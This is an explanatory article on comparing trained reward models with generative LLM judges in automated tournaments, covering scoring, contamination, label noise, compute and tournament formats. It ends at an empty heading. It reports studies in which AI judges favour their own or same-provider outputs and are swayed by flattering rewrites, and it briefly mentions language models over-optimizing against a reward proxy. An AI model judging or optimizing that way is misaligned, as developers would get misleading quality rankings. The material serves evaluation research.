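# Comparing a trained reward model with a generative model as judges in an automated tournament

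## Reward models, generative judges and tournaments

A language model can give many responses to the same prompt, and its developers need to know which are better. Human judgement is slow and costly, so developers use other models for much of this work. A reward model, trained on records of human choices, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A generative judge is a language model that reads the responses and writes its verdict as text. Either kind can judge a tournament, in which responses are matched in pairs and the verdicts are combined into a ranking. That ranking can be stable, meaning further matches would not change it, and still be wrong, meaning people or verified answers would contradict it. This is much of the reason the two kinds of judge are hard to compare.

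### How a reward model learns from human choices

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward model scores responses in place of people, who could not read every response the last step produces.

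Each training example consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person preferred. Call the preferred response y⁺ and the other y⁻. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score r(x, y). To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one side wins depends only on the difference between two strengths:

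P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Each update therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other, most strongly for pairs the model ranks wrongly. According to Lambert, developers most commonly make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

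This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss. More generally, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state in *Poolwise* that any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt can be added to the score without changing any comparison between responses to that prompt. A poem that scores 4.1 is therefore not necessarily better than a software fix that scores 2.8. A score is also not the probability that an answer is correct. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the absolute value "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning".

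The part of the score that the training doesn't fix can still hold information in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open reward models and subtracted from every score the model's average score for reference responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. But when they used the adjusted scores to keep the best 30 percent of a pool drawn from many prompts, the average helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores had contained some information about which prompts had good responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for collecting preferences between responses to different prompts, which lets developers train for such comparisons deliberately. A tournament match normally compares two responses to the same prompt, so only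 the difference between their scores matters.

### How a generative judge reaches a verdict

A generative judge needs no scoring layer. It is a language model that receives judging instructions, the user's question and the material to assess, and writes its verdict as text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic forms. In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, which the paper calls single answer grading, it grades one answer.

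The pointwise form resembles a reward model in taking one response and returning one number, but the judge samples its text, so the same response can earn a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. *IRPM* (2026), which trains a judge to write a critique and then a score, treats the score as a random draw for this reason. Written grades are also coarse, whereas a reward model returns a number with many decimal places and almost never ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for grades from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, separate grades tied 59.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% when the same model was asked directly which response was better. The model could often tell two responses apart even when its grades tied. Where the reference labels (human votes or verified answers from outside the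 judges under test) favoured one of the tied responses, the pairwise verdicts were 78.5% accurate. *RRC* (2026) reports a related problem in a judge trained to grade single responses, whose near-certain predictions left little room to separate responses of similar quality.

Pairwise judging takes more evaluations than pointwise judging. According to *Think Before You Score* (2026), G candidates need G pointwise evaluations, but G(G − 1)/2 pairwise ones if every candidate meets every other. For eight candidates, that is 8 pointwise calls or 28 pairwise calls. Judging each pair in both orders, to check that the verdict holds, raises the pairwise count to 56.

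A generative judge may be only prompted or specially trained. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given instructions, and what it has learned about human preferences comes from its earlier training. A trained judge has learned from preference pairs, often the same pairs that would be used to train a reward model. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) had a model write several judgments of each pair, sorted them by whether the verdict matched the human choice, and trained the model towards the matching judgments and away from the rest. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses reinforcement learning without examples of good reasoning. The judge gets a reward of +1 when it picks the correct response and −1 otherwise.

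*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of what such training can change. A user asked for two ocean animal species. One assistant answered with dolphin and shark, and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The prompted judge's explanation praised the longer list as more comprehensive. A trained judge built on the same Llama model noted that the user had asked for two species and chose the answer that gave two.

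The phrase "reward model versus generative judge" can describe two different experiments. If both models were trained on the same pairs, the experiment mostly tests the form of the output, a bare number against a written verdict. If the generative judge is a large commercial model working from a prompt, training data and model size also differ, so a win for either side has several possible causes. Titles are little help in telling the two experiments apart, because many papers call a trained generative judge a "generative reward model".

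### A tournament with four candidates

Suppose a user asks a language model to explain the tides so that a ten-year-old could follow, and the model produces four candidate responses, A, B, C and D. In a round robin, each candidate meets every other, which makes six matches. The reward model scores the candidates 1.3, 0.4, 2.1 and −0.7, and the higher score wins each match. The generative judge reads the two responses in each match and writes a verdict. The results are as follows.

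| Match | Reward model | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A |
| A against C | C | A |
| A against D | A | A |
| B against C | C | B |
| B against D | B | B |
| C against D | C | C |

By number of wins, the reward model ranks the candidates C, A, B, D, and the generative judge ranks them A, B, C, D. The two judges give the same result in four of the six matches but produce different tournament winners.

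The reward model did not need the matches, since its four scores already put the candidates in order. Its verdicts also cannot form a cycle, because if C scores above A and A above B, then C scores above B. The generative judge made six separate decisions, so it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Repeating the round robin could also change the generative judge's verdicts, whereas the reward model would reproduce its own because it gives the same text the same score each time, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. This stability is not evidence that C is the best explanation of the tides. Checking that requires reference labels.

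Real tournaments follow this pattern at a larger scale, with various formats and rating formulas. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a tournament to pick one of eight outputs, with five verifier models voting on each match. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) runs repeated tournaments among responses to one query and uses the results as a reward to train the language model.

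### Rival judge or competitor

Generative models write responses as well as judge them, so a generative model can enter such an experiment in two quite different roles.

A generative model used as a rival judge ranks the same outputs as the reward model, ideally outputs that some other model wrote. The experimenter checks both rankings against reference labels to find out which judge ranks better. If the generative model is a competitor instead, it writes responses for the tournament and the reward model decides the matches. This measures how good its responses are by the reward model's standard, so a high finish is no evidence that the model judges well. RLHF uses this second arrangement, with the language model in training writing responses and the reward model scoring them.

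The result is hard to interpret when a model both competes and judges in the same tournament. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) marks these cases separately as self-judging. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) offers firmer evidence from medical questions. It compares the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer received from outside judges, so differences in answer quality can't explain the gap. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did.

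Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a strict definition, under which self-preference is the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior output over a similarly inferior output from another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Someone running a tournament doesn't need to settle this debate. If a generative model ranks its own response first, the ranking alone doesn't show whether the response was better, the model favoured its own output, or it guessed on a hard question.

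Related models raise the same concern. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 matches that people had already voted on. Three of the judges favoured systems from their own provider more than the voters had, and one favoured them less. Leaving out every match that involved a judge's own provider would keep judges apart from related models, but it would have removed 31 to 63% of Han and Kim's sample.

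A reward model can also be a biased judge. Lambert stresses that its score is only a proxy for what people want, and that training a language model hard against that proxy can over-optimize for it. A competitor trained against the same reward model that judges it is likely to score well whether or not people prefer its responses.

### What the ranking is for

People use these judges to pick the better of two candidates, choose the best of several, or rank whole systems. A judge can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, even though the tasks look similar.

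The simplest case is choosing the better of two responses. A developer who wants machine-made preference labels needs the right verdict on each pair, so the natural measure is verdict accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches the reference label. This measure counts all errors equally, however important the pair.

Best-of-N selection, which means choosing the best of several candidates for one prompt, depends almost entirely on how well the judge identifies the top candidate. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ranks the first one highest makes the best selection even if it scrambles the other three. If the judge ties all four, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. That judge may still score well over a whole dataset because it can tell prompts that drew good responses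 from prompts that drew bad ones, but this ability doesn't help it choose among four answers to a single prompt.

Ordering whole systems means ranking the models that wrote the responses, over many prompts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge compares systems prompt by prompt and an aggregation method converts the verdicts into one strength per system. One such method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which here estimates the strengths of systems from the judge's verdicts, rather than scores for single responses from human choices as in reward-model training. Because each strength is based on many verdicts, a judge can be wrong about individual pairs quite often and still order the systems correctly, provided that its errors are noise that averages out. More matches will not remove bias, meaning errors that keep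 favouring one side. A judge with fairly high verdict accuracy can thus put two close systems in the wrong order if its few mistakes all help the same one.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) concludes that judges need to be tested separately on how well they rank systems, and Landesberg asks for a separate test of how well they choose among responses to the same prompt. A claim that one judge "ranks better" than another could refer to either task, so readers need to know which one the researchers measured.

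## Setting up a fair comparison between the two judges

The comparison begins with a written question that names the task, because the task determines the measure. For choosing between two responses, the measure is verdict accuracy. For best-of-N selection, it is the quality of the response each judge picks. When the task is to rank systems, it is agreement with a reference ranking, such as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. The question should also specify whether the experiment compares two available judges as they are or isolates the effect of their form of output. The second experiment is much harder to arrange because both judges need the same base model, the same training data and equally careful tuning.

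### Prompts and candidates

The mix of prompts can decide which judge wins. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models and prompted judges on the same pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. On competition mathematics, Claude 3.5 picked the correct response in 86% of pairs, against 68% for a small reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias. On programming tasks, the reward model did better, with 74% against Claude's 54%. The prompts should therefore match the mix expected in use, and it helps to report results for each subject separately.

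A prompt can't help distinguish the judges if the candidate responses are all correct or all wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped these prompts, along with most of those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Response pairs from the remaining prompts are more informative, but accuracy on them measures how well a judge does on prompts of middling difficulty rather than in ordinary use.

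Both judges then need to read the same candidates, with the same text removed or cut short. It helps if a single model outside the comparison wrote all the candidates for a prompt. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 test pairs built this way, each with one correct and one incorrect response from GPT-4o, so a judge could not find the right answer by recognising a stronger model's style. These pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge, since it had got every one of those questions wrong at least once. Tan and colleagues also removed responses that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format, since a judge could otherwise have earned points for noticing the format.

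Ready-made test sets do not always suit both judges. RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, mostly tests whether a judge can pick the best of four responses, and *CE-RM* (2026) gives no results on it for pairwise judges because the benchmark's design doesn't accommodate them. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) worked around this by having judges compare the responses in pairs and combining the verdicts. Their judges, 13 general-purpose models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, found the best response 19.7% of the time on average, below the 25% expected from guessing. Grading the responses one at a time gave 17.3%. Judges this weak can't show which protocol is better, so a short pilot should confirm that both judges beat chance.

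### Test contamination

A judge that has trained on the test pairs will look better than it is. Even if the test pairs were kept out of training, they are easier to judge when they come from the same source as the training data than when they come from a new one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a generative judge on pairs from four preference datasets, including HelpSteer3, and ran some of their tests on HelpSteer3's separate validation set. At least one test set should come from a source that neither judge trained on.

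The experimenter checks for leaks by listing the reward model's training datasets and searching them for the test prompts and responses. Exact matching misses lightly edited copies, but fuzzy matching catches small changes of wording. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* when they trained their own scoring model for mathematics, excluding any training problem whose fuzzy-match similarity to a test problem exceeded 80. An experimenter who can't retrain the reward model can apply the same rule to the test set and drop the matching pairs for both judges. This will still miss translations and thorough paraphrases.

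A commercial generative judge usually comes with no list of training data to search for test material, so the best remedy is to test it on material newer than the model. Frick and colleagues took their human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between responses from two anonymous models. They point out that they can repeat the collection at any time, which would largely remove the effect of earlier leaks.

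The search should also cover who wrote the training responses. If one competitor wrote many of the preferred ones, the reward model may have learned to favour its style. Chen and colleagues trained their judge on evaluations written by a large Qwen model, so a tournament with Qwen competitors would need the same caution.

### Noise in the reference labels

The reference labels should not come from a model of the same kind as either judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) scores its judges against labels from another generative judge, which agreed with vote-based labels on 79% of held-out story pairs. That may be good enough for comparing generative judges with each other, but a scalar reward model in the same test would lose points for avoiding mistakes that generative judges tend to share.

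Human votes avoid this problem but contain errors of their own. Suppose that 25% of the votes, at random, name the wrong response. A judge with true accuracy a then matches the vote when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.

If a quarter of the human votes are wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 0.90 has a measured accuracy of 0.70, and one with a true accuracy of 0.80 has a measured accuracy of 0.65. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to five, and even a perfect judge would score only 0.75. In general, if a share f of the votes is wrong, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f, and the true accuracy is (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f). If two people vote independently on some of the pairs, the rate at which they agree gives an estimate of f. At f = 0.25, they would agree only 62.5% of the time.

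The correction fails when the errors are not random. If voters tend to prefer longer answers, and the reward model learned from similar votes, it will repeat their mistakes and get credit for them. Keeping only unanimous votes does not solve this problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) took this approach, using 1,132 of the 1,814 human-judged comparisons in the MT-Bench dataset. Requiring unanimity removes random errors, but not biases that all the voters share. It also removes close comparisons, so every judge looks more accurate than it would be in use. Verified answers avoid these biases, but they exist only for tasks with a checkable result.

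### Separating the form of output from the protocol

The usual comparison sets a pointwise reward model against a pairwise generative judge. These differ in two ways at once. One returns a number and the other writes text, but one also reads each response alone while the other reads both together. If the generative judge wins, either difference could be the reason. Separating them takes four judges:

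| | Pointwise: reads one response at a time | Pairwise: reads both responses together |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A number for each response, and the higher number wins | One number for the pair, the chance that the left response is better |
| Generative | A written grade for each response, and the higher grade wins | A written verdict that names the better response |

Comparing two judges in the same column isolates the effect of writing, and comparing two in the same row isolates the effect of reading the responses together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that "pointwise" and "pairwise" describe how a model judges as well as how it was trained. For example, an ordinary reward model learns from pairs but judges pointwise.

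In a hypothetical example, the scalar judges reach 70% pointwise and 74% pairwise, and the generative judges reach 71% and 76%. An experimenter who ran only the usual two, the pointwise scalar judge and the pairwise generative judge, would find a six-point gap and might attribute it to the written verdict. With all four results, the experimenter could see that writing a verdict adds one or two points and reading the responses together adds four or five.

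Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the judge's form of output. *RRC* trained a reward model and a generative judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference dataset, and the generative judge was clearly more accurate on two benchmarks. But the generative judge also read both responses together, and the dataset included human explanations, which the reward model's training loss cannot use. The judges differ even more in Chen and colleagues' results, where an 8-billion-parameter generative judge averages 81.5% and the best scalar model averages 80.6%. The scalar model has 27 billion parameters, a different base model and different training data, so the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of output form.

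Mahan and colleagues came closest to the full design. They trained three of the four types, all but the pointwise generative judge, from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. On new pairs from the training source, the pointwise reward model, the pairwise scalar model and the best generative judges all reached about 73 to 74% accuracy, so neither pairwise judging nor generating text made much difference on familiar material. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) isolates the effect of pairing for scalar models and reports 95% accuracy for pairwise judging and 91% for pointwise, but it used images of vehicles, so the result may not carry over to text.

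Even identical training data can favour one side. *PaTaRM* (2025) trained scalar models on the same selected subset as its generative judge, and one of them did worse than an existing reward model built on a weaker base model. The paper attributes this to the small amount of data, which suggests that a matched experiment may understate what a scalar model can do. The training method also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, an untrained judge reached 60.0%. Training on its own successful reasoning raised this to 60.7%, imitating a larger model's reasoning to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning to 83.2%. A careless choice of method could therefore lower the generative judge's score by more than 20 points, so both judges need similar tuning effort.

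### Pointwise grades, pairwise verdicts and probabilities

Reading both responses together helps a judge notice small differences, including ones that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses each of four open models preferred, then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases with pairwise judging and 9% with pointwise grades.

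Pointwise grades may be this steady partly because they miss some differences in quality. On pairs that Tripathi and colleagues had made equal in quality, where a tie was the right answer, pointwise grades tied 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases. But pointwise grades also tie when one response is better, as Landesberg found with GPT-5, and a judge that can't tell two responses apart won't switch its preference between them either.

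The same judge can give finer grades if we average all the grades it could give, weighted by their probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible grade before it writes one, and the usual practice keeps only the most likely. In an example from Wang, Zhang and Choi, the most likely grade for both responses was 5, a tie, but the averages were 3.84 and 3.31. Across their tests with four judges, the average was more accurate than the most likely output in 92 of 120 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B grading single responses on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of response pairs, averaging raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

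The gain was smaller when the same Llama judge wrote out its reasoning first, from 69.6% to only 72.7%, because the explanation commits the model to one grade and the probabilities bunch around it. *RRC* reports the same effect. Reasoning can still help judges, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that judges trained to reason beat judges trained to answer directly at every size it studied. A team therefore has to choose between reading the probabilities of a direct answer and sampling several reasoned ones. Some commercial models don't expose the probabilities, which leaves only sampling.

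Whether a judge should compare two responses or grade each one separately may depend on its ability. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's RewardBench tests without written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 90.5% when picking the better of two responses and 88.0% when grading them separately. Smaller models often did better with separate grading.

### Presentation order, ties and inconsistent verdicts

A pairwise judge may favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. The standard precaution is to run every pair twice with the order swapped. Running each pair once in a random order takes half as many runs and prevents position from consistently helping one candidate, but it makes individual verdicts noisier. A pointwise judge needs neither precaution because it scores each response separately.

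Swapping the order of the responses can change the judge's verdict. If the judge provides probabilities, it is better to average them before deciding. Suppose it gives response A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. The separate verdicts would be A and then B, which cancel out, but the average is 65%, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-8B and a tie option, Wang, Zhang and Choi raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% by averaging first.

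If a judge gives no probabilities, the scoring rule must specify how to count contradictory verdicts. Tan and colleagues count a verdict as correct if the judge picks the right response in both orders, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. RewardBench instead gives half a point for a tie. The choice of rule can change which judge wins. Suppose a generative judge is right in both orders on 70% of pairs, wrong in both on 10% and contradicts itself on 20%. It scores 70% under Tan and colleagues' rule and 80% if each contradiction earns half a point. A reward model with 75% accuracy, which almost never ties, would beat it only under the first rule.

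Judges contradict themselves often enough for the scoring rule to matter. *J1* (2025) trained both pairwise and pointwise generative judges. Its best pairwise judge gave contradictory verdicts on up to 20% of pairs, while its pointwise judge tied on as few as 9%. The pointwise judge was more accurate under a strict rule. If the tournament splits a tied match between the two candidates, half a point better reflects how the verdict affects the ranking. The rate of contradictions is worth reporting separately under either rule. Ties in the human votes can simply be left out, as Frick and colleagues did, as long as the team removes the same pairs for both judges.

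### Matching the compute

A generative judge takes more computation than a reward model because it writes out its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Montgomery and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed to check 32 solutions to a competition problem. Their scoring model used 4.1 × 10¹⁴ and a generative judge used 3.1 × 10¹⁶, nearly 76 times as many. Most of that difference comes from the models' sizes, 1.5 billion parameters for the scoring model and 32 billion for the generative judge. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so two models of equal size would have differed by a factor of perhaps three or four. The difference in waiting time can be larger than the difference in computation, because a model processes its input in parallel but must write its output in sequence.

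Pairwise judging also takes more compute because it requires more verdicts. The approximate totals below assume eight candidates, a 100-token prompt, 400-token responses, 600-token written verdicts and judges of the same size. They treat every token as taking the same compute and leave out the judging instructions.

| Judge | Tokens per evaluation | Evaluations | Tokens per candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
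| Reward model | 500 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Pointwise generative judge | 1,100 | 8 | 1,100 | 8,800 |
| Pairwise generative judge, every pair in both orders | 1,500 | 56 | 10,500 | 84,000 |

The pairwise generative judge uses 21 times as much compute as the reward model, and taking five votes on each verdict would raise that to 105 times. If both judges had a budget of 84,000 tokens, the team could average the scores of 21 reward models or run one about 21 times larger. If both had 4,000 tokens, the generative judge could write only two verdicts for the whole set of eight candidates.

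Few published comparisons account for this. Every generative score in Mahan and colleagues' main results is a majority vote over 32 samples, and the voting alone added 1.6 points on one test set and 3.8 on another. A sensible comparison would report two results, one with each judge in its normal configuration and one with equal compute. For best-of-N selection, the compute budget should also include generating the candidates. Montgomery and colleagues needed 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations to generate the 32 solutions, so the compute for checking them once with the generative judge would have been enough to generate about 50 more.

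### Fixing the analysis and testing the difference

Before the judges see any test pair, the team should write down the main measure, the tie rule, the exclusions, the number of pairs and the generative judge's prompt. Frick and colleagues' results show how much the prompt can matter. Claude 3.5 averaged 68% across five subjects with one prompt, behind only one of nine reward models, but 59% with another, behind eight of them. The team should choose the prompt on separate pairs, because if it tried several on the test pairs, it could report whichever result it liked.

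Since both judges decide the same pairs, the significance test should be a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one judge is right. Suppose that on 1,000 pairs both judges are right on 630 and both wrong on 160. Only the reward model is right on 120, and only the generative judge on 90. Their accuracies are 75% and 72%, and the test statistic is

z = (120 − 90) / √(120 + 90) = 2.07.

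If the judges were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the reward model's lead runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the true gap could be negligible. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would give a z of only 1.5, because it would not account for both judges seeing the same easy and hard pairs.

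The same rates on 300 pairs give 36 against 27 and a z of 1.13. If the judges were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the test was too small to show that they are equally good. With this much disagreement, the experiment needs about 1,800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap.

Noisy labels raise the number of pairs needed. When the judges disagree, a wrong label reverses which one is counted as correct, but it doesn't change how often they disagree. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, the expected lead and z are both half what they would be with clean labels. Getting the same z then takes four times as many pairs.

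The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent and that each verdict is either right or wrong. Four candidates for one prompt make six pairs, and a judge that misinterprets the prompt may get several of them wrong. Counting them as six independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data. Here it should resample whole prompts rather than single pairs. The bootstrap works equally well when ties earn half a point.

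## Running the tournament and computing ratings

Once the prompts, candidates and labels are fixed, the team must decide which candidates to compare and how to turn the verdicts into a ranking. Neither decision changes the order when a scalar reward model judges a single prompt, but both can change the winner when the judge is a generative model. The schedule of comparisons also largely determines how much compute a generative judge uses.

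### Four tournament formats

A round robin among N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 matches, and the candidate with the most wins ranks first. No match depends on the result of another, so they can all run in parallel.

A knockout starts by pairing the candidates at random. The loser of each match drops out, and the winners pair up again until one candidate is left. Each match removes one candidate, so a knockout with N candidates takes N − 1 matches. Eight candidates need three rounds and 32 need five. If the number of candidates isn't a power of two, some get a bye, which means they advance to the next round without playing.

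The sequential champion format also takes N − 1 matches. The first two candidates meet, the winner becomes champion and meets the third, and so on down the list. This is easy to program, but the matches can't run in parallel, and a candidate's place on the list affects its chance of winning. With eight candidates, each of the first two must win seven matches to finish as champion, while the last needs only one win.

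Swiss-style matching comes from chess and eliminates no candidates. Each round pairs candidates that have similar records and haven't yet met. After three rounds with eight candidates, one has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none. These 12 matches give a rough order, and further rounds can separate candidates that are still tied.

The table gives the cost of each format. The number of calls assumes that a generative judge sees every pair in both orders.

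| Method | 8 candidates | 32 candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 matches, 56 calls | 496 matches, 992 calls | Full ranking |
| Knockout | 7 matches, 14 calls | 31 matches, 62 calls | Winner only |
| Sequential champion | 7 matches, 14 calls | 31 matches, 62 calls | Winner only |
| Swiss, minimum rounds | 12 matches, 24 calls | 80 matches, 160 calls | Rough ranking |
| Scalar reward model | 8 scorings | 32 scorings | Full ranking |

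### Why a reward model only sorts

With a scalar reward model, the team can score each response once and sort the scores instead of running matches. The scores cannot form a cycle, and the candidate with the highest score would win every match, so a round robin, a knockout and a sequential champion format would all produce the same winner unless two scores are exactly equal.

This works only if the model scores each response alone and gives it the same score in every match. A scalar model that reads both responses together can produce a cycle. A pointwise generative judge can too if it writes a new grade for each match, since its grades vary from run to run. Storing one grade per response prevents these cycles but leaves many ties.

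Even a scalar reward model can produce a cycle when the team compares systems by how many prompts each one wins. Suppose its scores rank three systems A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. Ranking the systems by average score avoids the cycle, as long as they all answered the same prompts, but it gives more weight to prompts where the scores are widely spread.

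### Cycles in a generative judge's verdicts

Suppose a generative judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a knockout among the three, one gets a bye to the final. If A gets the bye, B beats C and then loses to A. In the same way, B or C wins if it gets the bye, so the draw alone decides the result.

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A in a round robin, each candidate has one win and one loss. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating, however many times the same verdicts are repeated. Three equally good candidates whose matches were coin tosses would also get roughly equal ratings. To tell the two situations apart, the team has to keep the results for each pair as well as the ratings.

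Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often LLM judges' preferences are non-transitive. Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared responses to the roughly 800 instructions in AlpacaEval, a public test set. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities over both presentation orders and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They counted both full cycles and inconsistent patterns with ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

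By this measure, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three systems differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23%. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, the rates fell to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the inconsistency therefore involved near-ties, and full cycles were rare. Both judges are old models, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

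GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely produced full cycles, but that doesn't make it a good judge. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of its three preferences. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases decided its verdicts once they had averaged out the effect of position. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response would never produce a cycle.

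When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, its verdicts became more consistent across presentation orders, but they also formed more cycles. For three systems of similar strength, the number of instructions with a full cycle rose from 23 to 47.

### How errors build up in a knockout

A single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate from a knockout. If that candidate wins each match with probability 0.8, it survives three rounds with probability 0.8³ = 0.51 and five rounds with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. In a sequential champion format with eight candidates, its chance of winning the tournament ranges from 0.21 if it plays in the first match to 0.80 if it enters last, and averages 0.42 over random orders.

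These figures hold if errors in different matches are independent and the candidate has the same chance against every opponent. In practice, later opponents tend to be stronger, which lowers the chance of surviving. Errors also tend to repeat. In the extreme case, the judge either picks the best candidate in every match or rejects it in every match, depending on the candidate's style. If the judge picks it on 80% of prompts, the chance of surviving is 0.8 however many rounds there are.

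Deciding each match by a majority of several verdicts reduces the effect of independent errors. With three independent verdicts that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The best candidate then survives three rounds with probability 0.72 and five with probability 0.58. For eight candidates, a knockout with three verdicts per match takes 21 verdicts, not far short of the 28 in a round robin. For 32 candidates, it takes 93 verdicts instead of 496, so voting makes more sense in a large knockout. The gain is smaller if the judge repeats the same mistake.

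### When a round robin picks an acceptable answer

Often the team needs only an acceptable candidate, such as any correct solution to a maths problem, rather than the best one. Suppose *a* candidates are acceptable and *b* are not. The following lemma gives a condition under which a round robin is certain to pick an acceptable one.

**If the judge gives the wrong verdict in fewer than a/2 of the matches between an acceptable and an unacceptable candidate, the candidate with the most wins is acceptable.**

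To prove this, let e be the number of wrong verdicts in those matches. The acceptable candidates together win ab − e matches against unacceptable ones and a(a − 1)/2 matches among themselves. Their average number of wins is therefore b + (a − 1)/2 − e/a, and at least one of them wins at least that many. An unacceptable candidate can win at most b − 1 matches against other unacceptable ones and e against acceptable ones, for a total of b − 1 + e. The average is larger than this maximum when e < a/2.

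In a round robin with four acceptable candidates out of eight, the winner will still be acceptable even if the judge errs in one of the 16 matches between an acceptable and an unacceptable candidate. Cycles among the acceptable candidates, or among the unacceptable ones, don't change this. In a knockout, by contrast, one wrong verdict in the final can make an unacceptable candidate the winner.

The lemma describes the worst case, in which every error helps the same unacceptable candidate. A round robin will often pick an acceptable candidate even with more errors than the lemma allows. But if only one candidate is acceptable, the lemma allows no errors, so its guarantee is weakest on the hardest prompts.

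### Knockouts with trained judges

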